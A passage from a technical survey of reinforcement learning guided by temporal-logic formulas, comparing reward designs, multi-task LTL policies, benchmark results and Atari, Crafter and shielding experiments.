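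### Measuring how nearly a formula is satisfied

None of these remedies rewards an agent for getting closer to a goal it has not yet reached. That requires a reward that depends on a quantity such as distance. *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Li, Ma and Belta, 2017) uses the robustness degree, which measures by how much a run satisfies or violates a formula. The robustness of "and" is the minimum of its parts' robustness, while "eventually" takes the maximum over time and "always" takes the minimum over time.

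Suppose a number $s$ must eventually lie between 5 and 10, and its values are 11, 6 and 7. The first value misses the range by 1, so it scores −1. The other two are inside it by 1 and 2, so they score 1 and 2. The robustness is the highest score, 2. Any run with positive robustness satisfies the formula. Li and colleagues tested the method on simulated navigation tasks, and Belta's group also tried robustness rewards on a Baxter robot.

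A score built from minimums and maximums can hide progress. Suppose the corridor's labels are degrees of closeness, so that "coffee" is 1 in cell 1 and falls by 0.25 per cell, and "desk" does the same from the other end. In cell 3, where the agent starts, both labels are 0.5, so the score for $\mathsf{F}(\text{coffee} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{desk})$ is 0.5. A single step in either direction does not change it. The score first rises, to 0.75, when the agent has moved left to cell 2 and then right to cell 4. An agent that picks left or right at random has a 1 in 8 chance of starting with these three moves, and a 1 in 64 chance of starting with the six moves that complete the task. The graded score therefore provides a signal earlier than the yes-or-no reward, but it does not reward the first step towards the coffee.

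Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, tested this kind of reward more widely, in twelve environments. Their quantitative reward monitors update a score between 0 and 1 at every step. They compared agents trained on these scores with agents trained on yes-or-no monitors and on hand-written rewards, mostly those supplied with each environment. The table gives the average task completion during training, in per cent, for six of the environments.

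| Environment | Hand-written reward | Yes-or-no monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | 99.1 | 4.8 | 94.8 |
| Pendulum (swinging up and balancing) | 74.4 | 45.0 | 72.1 |
| Mountain Car (driving out of a valley) | 39.8 | 37.0 | 42.3 |
| Taxi (gridworld) | 71.2 | 46.5 | 52.8 |
| Conveyor Belt (gridworld) | 61.0 | 27.1 | 28.7 |
| Frozen Lake (gridworld) | 58.9 | 62.2 | 59.0 |

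The graded monitor beat the yes-or-no monitor in eleven of the twelve environments. It did worse in the other, Frozen Lake, although Adalat and Belardinelli write that it consistently does at least as well. The largest gains came in tasks with continuous states. They explain that in gridworlds the obvious measure of distance ignores obstacles and can draw the agent towards the wrong side of a wall.

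These figures may make the graded monitor look somewhat better than it is. In the worked example, balancing a pole on a cart, task completion is the average of the same two numerical labels that the graded monitor uses, so an agent trained on those labels is in effect trained on the measure used to evaluate it.

Someone also has to supply the values for a graded label. In the cart environment, the label "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls linearly to 0 at an angle of 0.209 radians, which is easy to write because the simulator reports the angle. A graded label for "the cup is full" would need a sensor that measures how full the cup is. The sensor for a yes-or-no label can be simpler, but an agent that has to find the event by chance may need far more attempts.

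### Combining deadlines with an automaton

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a related language for measured quantities and real time. Its basic statements are inequalities, such as "the position is greater than 3", and its operators can carry time limits. The usual reward for STL tasks is robustness, which depends on the whole run. Two agents in the same state can have different robustness scores because one came close to a violation earlier, so the reward is again non-Markovian.

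Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, solve this with a reward machine that has a clock. The machine keeps a list of active deadlines and the time elapsed on each, and the agent observes this list along with the state. They tested it in five simulators, from the cart with a pole to a robotic hand, with five runs of 400,000 steps for each method.

In every experiment, a rescaled horizontal position had to rise above 3 and later fall below −3 without leaving the range from −6 to 6. A harder version also required the position to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps after each visit to a target. The competing agents received the robustness score as a reward at every step. For memory, they had either the last 5, 50 or 500 positions or a recurrent network, which learns what to remember.

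Without the deadline, agents with the reward machine quickly learned to satisfy the formula every time, and the competitors matched them only in one robot-arm simulator. The competitors did much worse with the deadline, while the agents with the reward machine still satisfied the formula every time or nearly every time.

The paper also includes a version of the machine that uses only yes-or-no conditions. It satisfied the formulas almost as often as the graded version, which mainly achieved larger safety margins. Graded information therefore can't be the main reason for the good results. The explicit record of stages and deadlines is a more likely reason, but the competitors differed in both memory and reward, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The targets were also fairly easy to find, since the agent only had to move one coordinate far enough in either direction.

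Bozkurt and colleagues limited the list of deadlines to 50 entries and acknowledged that this could be too few for formulas that start many deadlines at once.

### Long tasks with and without formulas

Sparse reward is common to long tasks in reinforcement learning. A reward of 1 for completing five subgoals in order, with no formula involved, would also arrive once in 100,000 random attempts. Kantaros and Wang describe the need for many samples as a well-known limitation of reinforcement learning, whether the designer writes rewards or formulas. Some of the remedies also come from outside temporal logic, including potential-based shaping and hindsight experience replay (2017), which treats the place where a failed run ended as if it had been the goal.

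Temporal logic makes the sparse-reward problem worse in one respect. Hand-written rewards usually include distances or angles, while a formula over yes-or-no propositions leaves them out. This probably partly explains why the hand-written rewards scored highest in nine of Adalat and Belardinelli's twelve environments. But the automaton divides the task into stages without further work from the designer. CRM and the hierarchical method depend on these stages, so an agent with a single reward at the end and no automaton can't use either method.

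The time an agent takes to make the first proposition true matters most for the choice of test environments. In the five-cell corridor, an agent that starts in the middle and picks left or right at random finds the coffee machine after 14 moves on average. In a corridor of 501 cells, it needs about 188,000. Methods that rely only on the automaton therefore work best where events lie close together, as they do in small grids. This explains the preference for small worlds better than the theorem about rare transitions does. These methods can also work in continuous worlds, as the HalfCheetah laps show, if the agent comes across the relevant events often enough.

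Graded measures can guide an agent over longer distances, but they need coordinates and angles. A simulator provides their exact values, whereas a robot would have to estimate them from its sensors.

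## Controlled comparisons of agents that follow many formulas

Most of the agents described so far learn one formula each, so a new task requires training again. A multi-task LTL policy takes the formula as an input, so one round of training should also cover formulas that come later. Researchers who build these policies have run some of the field's most careful comparisons, changing only the method, the number of propositions, the robot or the sensor. Moving from a grid to a continuous plane affected their results less than one might expect.

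### How a policy receives its task

An agent that learns one formula can keep separate estimates for each automaton state. This doesn't work for a multi-task policy, because a new formula has a new automaton whose states never appeared in training. The designer therefore has to describe the remaining task in a form that carries over between formulas. The table shows what the policy receives at the start of the coffee task under each of the six methods that Jackermeier and colleagues compare.

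| Method | Description of the task |
|---|---|
| LTL2Action | the formula itself, as a tree of operators and propositions |
| GCRL-LTL | reach coffee |
| GenZ-LTL | reach coffee, avoid plant |
| DeepLTL | reach {coffee} and avoid {plant}, then reach {desk} and avoid {plant} |
| StructLTL | the same sequence, with Boolean formulas in place of sets of labels |
| SemLTL | a list of numbers that describes the automaton state $q_0$ |

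LTL2Action (2021), by Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, rewrites the formula by progression after each label. A neural network then combines the parts of the formula's tree from the bottom up into a single list of numbers that describes the whole formula. In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) consider the main drawback to be that the policy has to learn what the temporal operators mean. The method also can't handle tasks that never end, because progression never reduces their formulas to "true".

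The other five methods first build an automaton, which handles the operators. GCRL-LTL (2023), by Qiu and colleagues, trains a policy to reach one proposition at a time. A second network estimates how well the agent can get from one goal to the next, and a search program uses these estimates to choose a path through the automaton. When a forbidden region is within easy reach, the program blocks the action that would take the agent there. Blocking actions works only with a fixed list of actions, so in continuous worlds GCRL-LTL needs a simplified set of controls.

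GenZ-LTL also handles one subgoal at a time, but each subgoal includes what to avoid. During training, one network estimates the risk of entering a forbidden region and another sets the weight of that risk in the current state.

DeepLTL gives the policy the whole remaining sequence of subgoals. A program searches the automaton for routes to acceptance and lists the labels to reach and avoid at each step. A recurrent network processes this list in reverse, ending with the current subgoal. If there are several routes, the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value. Training uses random sequences that gradually get longer and requires no formulas.

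StructLTL shortens the lists of labels. Suppose four propositions $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ can be true in any combination, and a transition requires one of the labels $\{a\}$, $\{a,b\}$, $\{a,d\}$ or $\{a,b,d\}$. StructLTL replaces them with $a \wedge \neg c$. The policy can then combine what it has learned about $a$, $c$ and "not". This makes little difference in ZoneEnv, where at most one colour is true at a time. It should help more in Warehouse, where the robot can stand in a region with both a vase and a crate.

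SemLTL computes a description of each automaton state from the formulas the state represents. Equivalent states in different automata get the same description, which lets the policy reuse its experience. The description has 138 numbers for ZoneEnv's four colours and 762 for LetterWorld's 12 letters.

### Six methods in four worlds

Jackermeier and colleagues trained ten policies per method in each world, each from a different random start, and ran every policy 512 times on each formula. Each world has ten formulas for tasks that end, so each figure in the next table is an average over 51,200 runs. All six methods use the same basic training algorithm. In ZoneEnv, the rewritten versions' success rates were within 1.1% of the original programs' rates.

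The comparison includes two forms of GenZ-LTL. The standard form uses observation reduction, a hand-written function that keeps only the part of the observation relevant to the current subgoal. The other gives the policy the full observation. Each figure is the fraction of runs that satisfied the formula.

| Method | LetterWorld | ZoneEnv | FrankaZoneEnv | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
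| GCRL-LTL | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.55 | – |
| DeepLTL | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| GenZ-LTL, reduced observation | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| GenZ-LTL, full observation | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| SemLTL | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| StructLTL | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The first two columns give little evidence that these methods need a grid. GCRL-LTL scores 0.01 lower on ZoneEnv's plane than in LetterWorld, and all the others score slightly higher there. The comparison isn't strict, because the formulas differ and LetterWorld has three times as many propositions. But the policies trained for 20 million steps in both worlds, so the plane didn't require more experience.

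With the robot arm in FrankaZoneEnv, most methods do much worse. GenZ-LTL with observation reduction succeeds almost every time with the same arm and the same 200 million training steps, so the arm's movements can't be the main reason. The scores around one half also vary widely between training runs, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.28 to 0.82 for GCRL-LTL and 0.23 to 0.67 for GenZ-LTL with the full observation. The study therefore can't rank the four methods in this group, but StructLTL is clearly ahead of them.

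Long tasks aren't necessarily the hardest. One LetterWorld formula asks for eight letters in a fixed order and forbids nothing. DeepLTL satisfied it almost every time, and LTL2Action did so 90% of the time. On the three LetterWorld formulas that contain "always", LTL2Action scored 0.02, 0.00 and 0.01. It was trained on sequences of things to reach and avoid, so it may never have learned what "always" means. DeepLTL scored between 0.53 and 0.79 on the same three formulas. It uses an automaton, in which "never step on $l$" and "don't step on $l$ until you reach $k$" both become an instruction to avoid $l$.

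For tasks that never end, Jackermeier and colleagues counted how many times each run completed the required cycle. In FrankaZoneEnv, GenZ-LTL with observation reduction averaged 35 cycles and StructLTL averaged 15. The order changes when the task is to reach a place and stay there, because the agent must decide when the final stay has begun. DeepLTL, SemLTL and StructLTL learn this decision as an extra action, while GenZ-LTL commits to the final stay automatically whenever that is safe. On these tasks in Warehouse, StructLTL scored 810 and GenZ-LTL with the full observation scored 103.

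The researchers who ran this comparison also developed DeepLTL, StructLTL and SemLTL, and some of them created Warehouse, where StructLTL has the best scores. But GenZ-LTL, a competing team's method, has the best scores in the other three worlds for tasks that end, so there is little sign that the researchers favoured their own work.

### Tasks that require planning ahead

GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL are myopic, because their policies receive only the current subgoal. To measure what this costs, Jackermeier and colleagues built a small grid with two one-way conveyor belts. The agent chooses a belt on its first move and can't leave it afterwards. Its task is

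$$\mathsf{F}(p_1 \wedge \mathsf{F}(p_2 \wedge \dots \wedge \mathsf{F}\,p_k)),$$

and both belts pass $p_1$ to $p_{k-1}$ in the right order. The last subgoal is either $a$, which only one belt leads to, or $b$, which only the other leads to. The formula names it, so an agent that takes the whole formula into account can always choose correctly.

For every $k$ above 1, GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL succeeded 50% of the time. Their policies choose a belt while pursuing $p_1$, which both belts reach. Always taking the same belt is right half the time. GCRL-LTL's search program plans a complete sequence, but the policy that chooses the belt receives only its first item. The other four methods generally kept high success rates up to $k = 32$.

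This test is easy apart from the initial choice, since the belt carries the agent past every subgoal. In an earlier and harder version, the agent has to find the belts and then step on $k$ tiles in the right order before it gets any reward. The methods that consider the whole task also did much worse in this version as $k$ rose towards 10. Some training runs reached 100%, some learned to enter the same room every time, and some never learned to collect a reward. An average of 50% can therefore come from a mixture of perfect and useless policies. Starting with easier tasks didn't help, because many runs failed to learn to reach even a single tile. Agents with a single formula face the same difficulties with exploration and sparse reward.

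A variant of ZoneEnv tests foresight on a continuous plane. If the robot enters a purple zone, all green zones disappear for the rest of the episode, so it has to avoid purple whenever it will need green later. StructLTL reached 92.7%, DeepLTL 83.6%, GenZ-LTL 70.0% and GCRL-LTL 66.9%. SemLTL reached only 67.5% although its policy receives a description of the whole task, so a policy can have the information it needs and still not learn to use it.

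Myopia matters wherever an action can't be undone, whether in a grid or a real building. For example, a robot that fetches something from a room whose door locks behind it may then be unable to finish its task.

### More propositions

The largest drop comes from adding propositions. Jackermeier and colleagues trained policies in FrankaZoneEnv with 8 to 12 coloured spheres and tested all of them on the same formulas, which mention only the first eight colours. The extra colours therefore made training harder but did not change the test tasks.

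Every method except GenZ-LTL with observation reduction got worse as the number of colours increased. GenZ-LTL with the full observation and GCRL-LTL had lost most of their success by 11 colours. StructLTL did best among the methods without observation reduction up to nine colours, then its performance fell sharply.

Jackermeier and colleagues attribute this mainly to grounding, meaning that the policy has to learn which of its inputs belong to which proposition. The simulator still supplies correct labels, but when the task is "reach cyan", the policy must find out by trial and error which few of its many input numbers give the cyan sphere's position. It has to do this for every colour, and each new colour adds more numbers to search through.

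Methods that use the whole task have a further difficulty, because the number of possible tasks also grows with the number of colours. Eight colours give 336 sequences of three different colours, and 11 give 990, not counting colours to avoid. This growth can't explain the losses of GCRL-LTL and GenZ-LTL, which never receive such sequences, so the grounding explanation fits their results better.

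Observation reduction removes the matching problem by hand. Suppose the current subgoal in ZoneEnv is to reach green and avoid red and purple. The reduction function passes on the 16 LiDAR readings for green and drops those for yellow. For red and purple it keeps the larger reading in each direction:

| Direction | Red | Purple | Passed on as "avoid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ahead | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
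| left | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The policy now receives 16 "reach" readings, 16 "avoid" readings and the five motion numbers, so it doesn't need to distinguish between colours. With 12 colours, the full observation would grow from 69 numbers to 197, but the reduced one would still have 37.

However, someone has to write this function, and it works only if each proposition has its own part of the observation. This isn't the case in Warehouse or on the conveyor belts, so GenZ-LTL has to use the full observation there. A camera image isn't divided by proposition either. A simple colour filter might be enough for flat coloured zones, but for cups and desks the designer would need a system that recognises them.

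The strongest evidence for the diagnosis comes from the two forms of GenZ-LTL, which differ only in what the policy receives and score 1.00 and 0.45 in FrankaZoneEnv. But reduction also makes the input smaller and the task more uniform, so the gap may have more than one cause. All policies had similar networks and the same number of training steps regardless of the number of colours, so longer training or larger networks might recover some of the lost performance.

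The number of propositions can't be the whole explanation either. LetterWorld has 12, and there DeepLTL scores 0.87 and StructLTL 0.90 after a tenth of the training steps. The grid seems to help here. Each letter has its own layer, with a 1 in two of the 49 cells, and the agent can reach one of them within a few moves, so the policy often gets clear evidence about which layer belongs to which letter. The arm has to steer towards small spheres in three dimensions and gets that evidence less often. The two worlds differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle whether the grid is the reason.

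In most multi-task methods, "red" and "green" are unrelated names, so a policy that has learned to reach one has to learn the other separately. PlatoLTL, a 2026 method by Cloete and colleagues, replaces such names with predicates that take parameters. A designer might use a single predicate "in a zone of colour $c$", so that a policy trained on some colours could also handle others. Neither benchmark suite includes PlatoLTL, so there is no controlled comparison with the methods above. The three people who developed JAXOLOTL also worked on PlatoLTL, and they still list open vocabularies among the field's main unsolved problems.

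### New formulas, other robots and other sensors

Guo and colleagues compared five methods in SpecRLBench, using the original programs, with five training runs per method and 100 test runs per trained policy. Four of the methods are described above. The fifth, RAD-embeddings, learns a numerical description of automata before it trains the policy. In each world, they tested the policies on formulas like those in training and on new kinds, such as longer sequences. The first figure in each cell is the success rate on familiar kinds of formula, and the second is the rate on new kinds.

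| Method | LetterWorld | ZoneEnv | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.59 / 0.01 | 0.58 / 0.04 | 0.37 / 0.00 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.76 / 0.66 | 0.85 / 0.63 | 0.90 / 0.82 |
| RAD-embeddings | 0.91 / 0.79 | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.96 / 0.75 |
| DeepLTL | 0.83 / 0.70 | 0.84 / 0.71 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
| GenZ-LTL | 0.98 / 0.94 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

GenZ-LTL's performance drops least, probably because its policy gets one subgoal at a time, however long the formula is. Its myopia does no harm here, since these worlds have no purple zones that make green ones disappear. Guo and colleagues developed GenZ-LTL, but it also leads in JAXOLOTL, which comes from a different team.

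The arm results fit the finding about propositions. DeepLTL scores 0.98 and 0.95 here with four colours, compared with 0.51 in JAXOLOTL with eight. The two studies use different formulas and controls, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Part of GenZ-LTL's advantage comes from how it handles forbidden regions. When the task was to keep visiting five letters while avoiding six others, GenZ-LTL violated the avoidance rule in 3% of runs, DeepLTL in 37% and GCRL-LTL in 56%. DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL use fixed thresholds to determine when a forbidden region is too close, and a threshold that suits one formula may not suit another.

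Guo and colleagues then used familiar kinds of formula to test the suite's harder variants, which had the car or the four-legged walker, camera images, limited sight in LetterWorld, or moving zones. For the robot arm, they applied the formulas to the whole arm instead of only the gripper, so that no part of it was allowed to touch a forbidden region. Each change tended to lower success rates and increase violations.

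These losses have less to do with temporal logic than the loss from extra propositions does. A four-legged robot is harder to control than a point robot whatever the task, and all the methods trained for 15 million steps. Switching from LiDAR to images means the policy has to find the zones in the pixels, and it also limits the robot's view to what is in front of it. The LetterWorld test isolated the effect of a limited view, which lowered success on its own.

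They also tested how policies trained with one robot performed in a plane with two. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 80% of runs when each robot had its own task, and in 69% when the robots had to be in certain zones at the same time. A central program tracked the shared formula, but the robots could not tell each other to wait.

### How much was computing cost?

Training time is unlikely to have kept researchers in simple worlds. Before it was cut to 3.7 minutes, training ten GenZ-LTL policies took 13.4 hours on a desktop computer, which can be done overnight. Training times that long encourage researchers to do fewer runs, but they wouldn't stop a determined team from trying something harder.

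Training time mattered more for large experiments. The policies in FrankaZoneEnv trained for ten times as many steps as those in ZoneEnv. Even at the old ZoneEnv speed, training ten of them would have taken more than five days for each method and each number of colours. Without faster software, few teams would have measured how success changes from 8 to 12 colours.

The speedups are also largest where the physics is simplest. At the largest scale that Jackermeier and colleagues tried, their version of ZoneEnv ran 5,010 times as fast as the original, partly because it models the robot more simply. FrankaZoneEnv, which still simulates a seven-jointed arm in detail, ran 35 times as fast as its original, and was faster only when at least 32 copies ran in parallel. Faster software has therefore widened the gap in computing time between simulating a plane with coloured zones and simulating a realistic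 robot, which gives researchers a new reason to stay with the simpler world.

Computing power hasn't solved the problem with propositions either. Most methods fail with 11 colours even after 200 million steps each, which is far more experience than anyone could collect on a physical arm.

### Exact labels in every run

Every policy in JAXOLOTL and SpecRLBench received exact labels, including those that worked from camera images. For a multi-task policy, the labels also determine which task description it receives next. If the task were to get coffee and then go to the desk, and the simulator gave a false coffee label, DeepLTL's program would delete the first step and the policy would head for the desk with no indication that it had skipped the coffee.

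In SpecRLBench, an episode in ZoneEnv can last 1,000 steps. If there were one false label per 1,000 steps on average, 63% of full-length episodes would contain at least one. Some false labels would do no harm because the proposition doesn't matter at that moment, but a single false report of a forbidden zone would count as a violation.

StructLTL also needs a list of the combinations of propositions that can occur, which it uses to find the shortest Boolean formula for a transition. In the StructLTL paper, Jackermeier and colleagues assume that the designer can supply this list. The list for Warehouse has 16 entries, but in a real building nobody could be sure that such a list was complete.

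## Attempts in Atari and Minecraft-like games

The designers of LetterWorld and Warehouse built the propositions into their simulators, which the programmers of Atari 2600 console games had no reason to do. The Arcade Learning Environment, the software researchers use to run these games, gives an agent the screen image and the score, and reads the number of remaining lives from a fixed address in the console's memory. A researcher who wants a proposition such as "the character has the key" must find a way to compute it. Experiments in such games can therefore help show whether missing labels have kept temporal-logic methods in the field's own simulators.

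### One room of Montezuma's Revenge

In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down ladders, jump over a rolling skull, fetch a key and climb back up to open one of two doors. The score stays at zero until the player reaches the key. In 2015 DQN, a deep version of Q-learning, reached human-level play in a number of Atari games from screen images alone, but it failed to score in this one.

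Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019), in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, gave their agent a formula over three propositions, key ($k$), door ($d$) and skull ($s$):

$$\mathsf{F}(k \wedge \mathsf{F}\,d) \wedge \mathsf{G}(d \to \mathsf{G}\,d) \wedge \mathsf{G}(s \to \mathsf{G}\,s)$$

The first part requires the agent to fetch the key and then reach a door. The other two require it to stay at the door once it gets there, and to stay at the skull if it touches it. Together the three parts forbid touching the skull, though none does so alone, as long as the agent can't touch the skull and a door at the same time. The paper had already used the same formula, with different proposition names, for a 40 by 40 gridworld, so the automaton could be reused.

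They simplified the game so that the agent could learn with a table of estimates. Of the console's 18 actions, they kept the six that have an effect in this room. This is a modest change, since an agent that picks at random from all 18 wastes two-thirds of its moves and so needs about three times as long. They also made the game slightly harder by replacing the chosen action with a random one 10% of the time.

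More importantly, Hasanbeig and colleagues located the objects in the pixel matrix for the agent, by a method they describe only briefly. The agent then learned over the resulting discrete states, of which there were more than 700,000. DQN had to work out this information from the images itself.

The skull rolls back and forth, and an agent without memory can't tell which way it is going. Hasanbeig and colleagues therefore modelled its positions and directions as a separate small machine and combined this with the automaton. Whenever the agent learned a high value for a move with the skull in one position, the program copied that value to every other skull position where the move had a lower value. This speeds up learning, but it can also make a jump look safe when the skull is close because it was safe when the skull was far away.

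After 10,000 episodes, which took over a day on a desktop computer, the agent opened the door. The paper shows a screenshot of this with the reward, but doesn't report a success rate or the number of training runs. The stated aim was to beat DQN's average score of zero. But DQN had no information about keys and doors, object positions or the skull's movement, so the comparison can't show how much the formula contributed. Measuring the formula's contribution would require a second agent with the same 700,000 states and no formula.

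The Pac-Man experiment did include such an agent. The formula required Pac-Man to eat two pieces of food in either order and never touch a ghost. With the formula, the agent found a stable winning policy after almost 80,000 episodes, while ordinary Q-learning with a reward for winning never won. However, the states recorded only the positions of Pac-Man and the four ghosts, so an agent without the automaton could not know which food it had eaten. A designer could have fixed this by adding two yes-or-no entries to the state. The game was also closer to a gridworld than to an arcade screen, since the agent received positions instead of pixels.

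### Learning the automaton from play

In the Montezuma experiment, the formula specified that the agent needed the key before the door. *DeepSynth* (Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues, 2019) removed this information and used a program to construct the automaton while the agent played the same room.

An image-segmentation program first divides the screen into objects. A proposition such as "rope" is true if the character's pixels overlap the rope's pixels in any of the last four frames. A solver searches for the smallest automaton that fits the sequence of labels so far. Each automaton state has its own DQN, which learns from the screen images. The agent also gets a bonus whenever it touches an object for the first time in an attempt. If the object's label is new, the automaton grows to include it. The game itself gives 100 points for the key and another 300 for a door.

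The automaton also revealed a shortcut: the agent had learned to skip the middle ladder and jump straight to the rope.

DeepSynth reached the door sooner than all the methods it was up against:

| Method | Steps before it found the door |
|---|---|
| h-DQN, a two-level DQN with internal rewards | 2 million |
| FeUdal, another two-level network | 100 million |
| LSTM, a recurrent network | 200 million |
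| DQN | never |
| Option-Critic, which learns reusable skills | never |
| earlier methods that learn reward machines | never |
| DeepSynth without the bonus | never |

The DeepSynth paper claims an improvement of two orders of magnitude over existing approaches. The comparison is probably with FeUdal and LSTM, because the same improvement over h-DQN would mean learning in about 20,000 steps, and DeepSynth's agent takes 150,000 frames just to phase out most of its random exploration.

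The last row shows that the automaton alone didn't help. Like automaton-based shaping in the corridor, it couldn't guide the agent to a key that the agent had never reached. The bonus for new objects did guide the agent there, and h-DQN found the door using internal rewards without an automaton.

DeepSynth comes closer than the earlier experiment to getting its labels from pixels. Nobody has to name the objects, since the algorithm works equally well with labels like "object 1" and "object 2". But Hasanbeig and colleagues only assume that an off-the-shelf segmentation program can find suitable objects. They cite one as an example but don't say which they ran, so readers can't tell how much of the work was done by hand.

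### Breakout from left to right

A formula can also change how an agent plays a game it could learn without one. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) starts with an agent that has its own observations and rewards, then adds a separate program, the "restraining bolt", that tracks a formula over other features of the world. The agent never sees those features and receives from the bolt only the state of the formula's automaton and some extra reward.

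One of their examples is Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The agent observes the position of the paddle and the position and direction of the ball. The bolt has access to the state of every brick, and its formula requires the agent to clear the columns from left to right. With 24 bricks, there are about 16.8 million possible combinations of remaining bricks, but the agent needs to track only its stage in the formula.

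An agent that could only move the paddle trained for an hour on a 4 by 5 wall of bricks, and one that could also shoot at the bricks trained for five minutes on a 4 by 6 wall. De Giacomo and colleagues chose these times so that training would always find a policy that followed the rule, though usually not the best one.

They also prove that the agent loses nothing by not seeing the bolt's features. The proof assumes that, given the agent's observations, its action and the automaton state, the hidden features have no further influence on what happens next. This isn't quite true in Breakout, because the ball bounces off remaining bricks but passes through gaps. The agents learned the rule anyway, so the missing information evidently didn't matter much on such small walls.

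In this experiment, the game simulator supplied the paddle, ball and bricks through what De Giacomo and colleagues call virtual sensors, so nobody had to write an object detector.

### Safety rules for thirty games

The largest set of Atari labels comes from safety research. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe and Kroening (2021) wrote 43 rules by hand for 30 games. In Assault, for example, the player must not let the gun overheat, and in Bowling the ball must not miss all the pins. Each rule has the form $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{unsafe}$. Their program identifies unsafe states from the number of lives, the reward and the screen image.

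They tested five kinds of trained agent, including DQN and its stronger successor Rainbow. All of them broke 24 of the rules, and only four rules held for every agent. Then they added a shield, a program that can override the agent's choice of action. Before each move, the shield tries every possible sequence of the next few steps in the emulator and allows only actions that can't lead to an unsafe state within those steps. Looking three steps ahead was enough to prevent all violations of the rules they considered simple.

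The shield can't look much further ahead, because the number of possible move sequences grows too fast. With 18 actions, there are 5,832 sequences of three moves and about 1.9 million sequences of five. The shield also needs an emulator that can try a move and then undo it, which a physical robot doesn't have.

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) replaces the emulator with DreamerV3, a system that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. The method samples possible futures from this model to estimate the probability that the agent will stay safe for a given number of steps. If the probability is too low, a backup policy takes over. On a small set of Atari games, this led to significantly fewer safety violations during training than other safety-aware methods.

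The guarantee is harder to get because the proof requires an accurate model in every state. To estimate the probability of 15 safe steps to within 0.1, the model's single-step predictions must be off by at most about 0.007. Goodall and Belardinelli call this assumption quite strong and suggest that accuracy in the safety-relevant states may be enough.

The policy in their experiments takes only pixels as input, but during training it also receives the correct labels for each image, which they assume an expert has provided. The related paper *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) trains a network to predict a cost for each state instead of a safe-or-unsafe label. This network can evaluate imagined futures, for which the emulator supplies no labels, but it still has to learn from examples with known costs.

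These safety rules use less temporal logic than the key-and-door task does. A rule that never changes needs no memory of earlier events, so its automaton has only two states, "safe so far" and "violated".

### Minecraft in name and in practice

The DeepSynth paper also reports results in a "Minecraft environment", which is the crafting gridworld of Andreas, Klein and Levine. The agent's state is one of 100 positions, and "iron" is true when it stands on an iron cell. DQN learned the four tasks with two events in 35 to 50 episodes, compared with 20 to 30 for DeepSynth, but DQN timed out on the three tasks with three or four events. The tasks test whether the agent visits marked cells in the right order, and it doesn't have to make a tool before it can mine.

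Crafter, the survival game that Hafner introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021), is much closer to the real Minecraft. The player must find food and water, build a shelter, fight monsters and make tools in a randomly generated world. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes its 22 achievements as a hierarchy up to eight levels deep. Collecting a diamond is at the deepest level and requires the player to make stone tools and mine iron first.

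Crafter is still a grid. *SmartPlay* (2023) describes it as a gridworld seen from above, with 17 actions. It is harder than the crafting gridworld because the agent must carry the right tools and stay alive as well as reach the right cell.

Labels are easy to get in Crafter because the game reports the player's health and inventory. "The agent has wood" can be checked by looking in the inventory, and each achievement could serve as a proposition without image recognition. *Craftax* (2024) offers a faster version of the game in which the agent can receive symbols instead of pixels. The symbolic version runs about ten times as fast as the pixel version. The paper argues that pixels add only an extra layer of learning to many of the abilities that Crafter tests. *ARM-FM* (2025) applies reward machines to a diamond task in Craftium, a three-dimensional Minecraft-like game.

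Deep reinforcement learning has succeeded in Minecraft itself without temporal logic. In 2023 Hafner and colleagues reported that DreamerV3 had learned to collect diamonds without human demonstrations. The agent received a reward for each of twelve items on the way from the first log to the diamond, as recorded in the game's inventory. Training therefore relied on stages defined by hand and exact labels from the simulator, much as a reward machine does.

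### Were the games out of reach?

Missing labels are a weak explanation for why researchers who accept labels from a simulator have stayed away from these games. Giacobbe and Kroening wrote rules for 30 Atari games in a single paper, and Crafter already supplies most of the necessary information. Labels would be a bigger obstacle for someone who wanted to get every proposition from the screen.

h-DQN and DreamerV3 show that reinforcement learning can handle these games despite their difficulty. Temporal-logic methods can use the same learning algorithms. DeepSynth runs a DQN in each automaton state, and Goodall and Belardinelli build on DreamerV3. Neither set of experiments suggests that adding a formula makes learning from images impossible.

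Incentives probably matter more. Atari researchers usually compare agents by game score, and a formula often adds little to that objective. The DeepSynth paper by Hasanbeig and colleagues notes that the main goal in most Atari games is to avoid obstacles or collect items in no particular order. Montezuma's Revenge is an exception, which may be why both experiments with ordered tasks used it. But a formula for that game also reveals part of the solution, so the score of an agent given the formula can't be compared fairly with that of an agent that had to discover the key's purpose. LetterWorld and ZoneEnv avoid this problem because the formula defines the task and every method receives it.

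The sample is small and the teams overlap. Hasanbeig and Kroening worked on both Montezuma experiments and on the 43 safety rules, so the choice of games partly reflects the interests of one group. Neither Montezuma experiment reports how often its program misidentified an object. A designer would need that figure before replacing the emulator's clean, fixed graphics with a camera.

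## Experiments with unreliable labels
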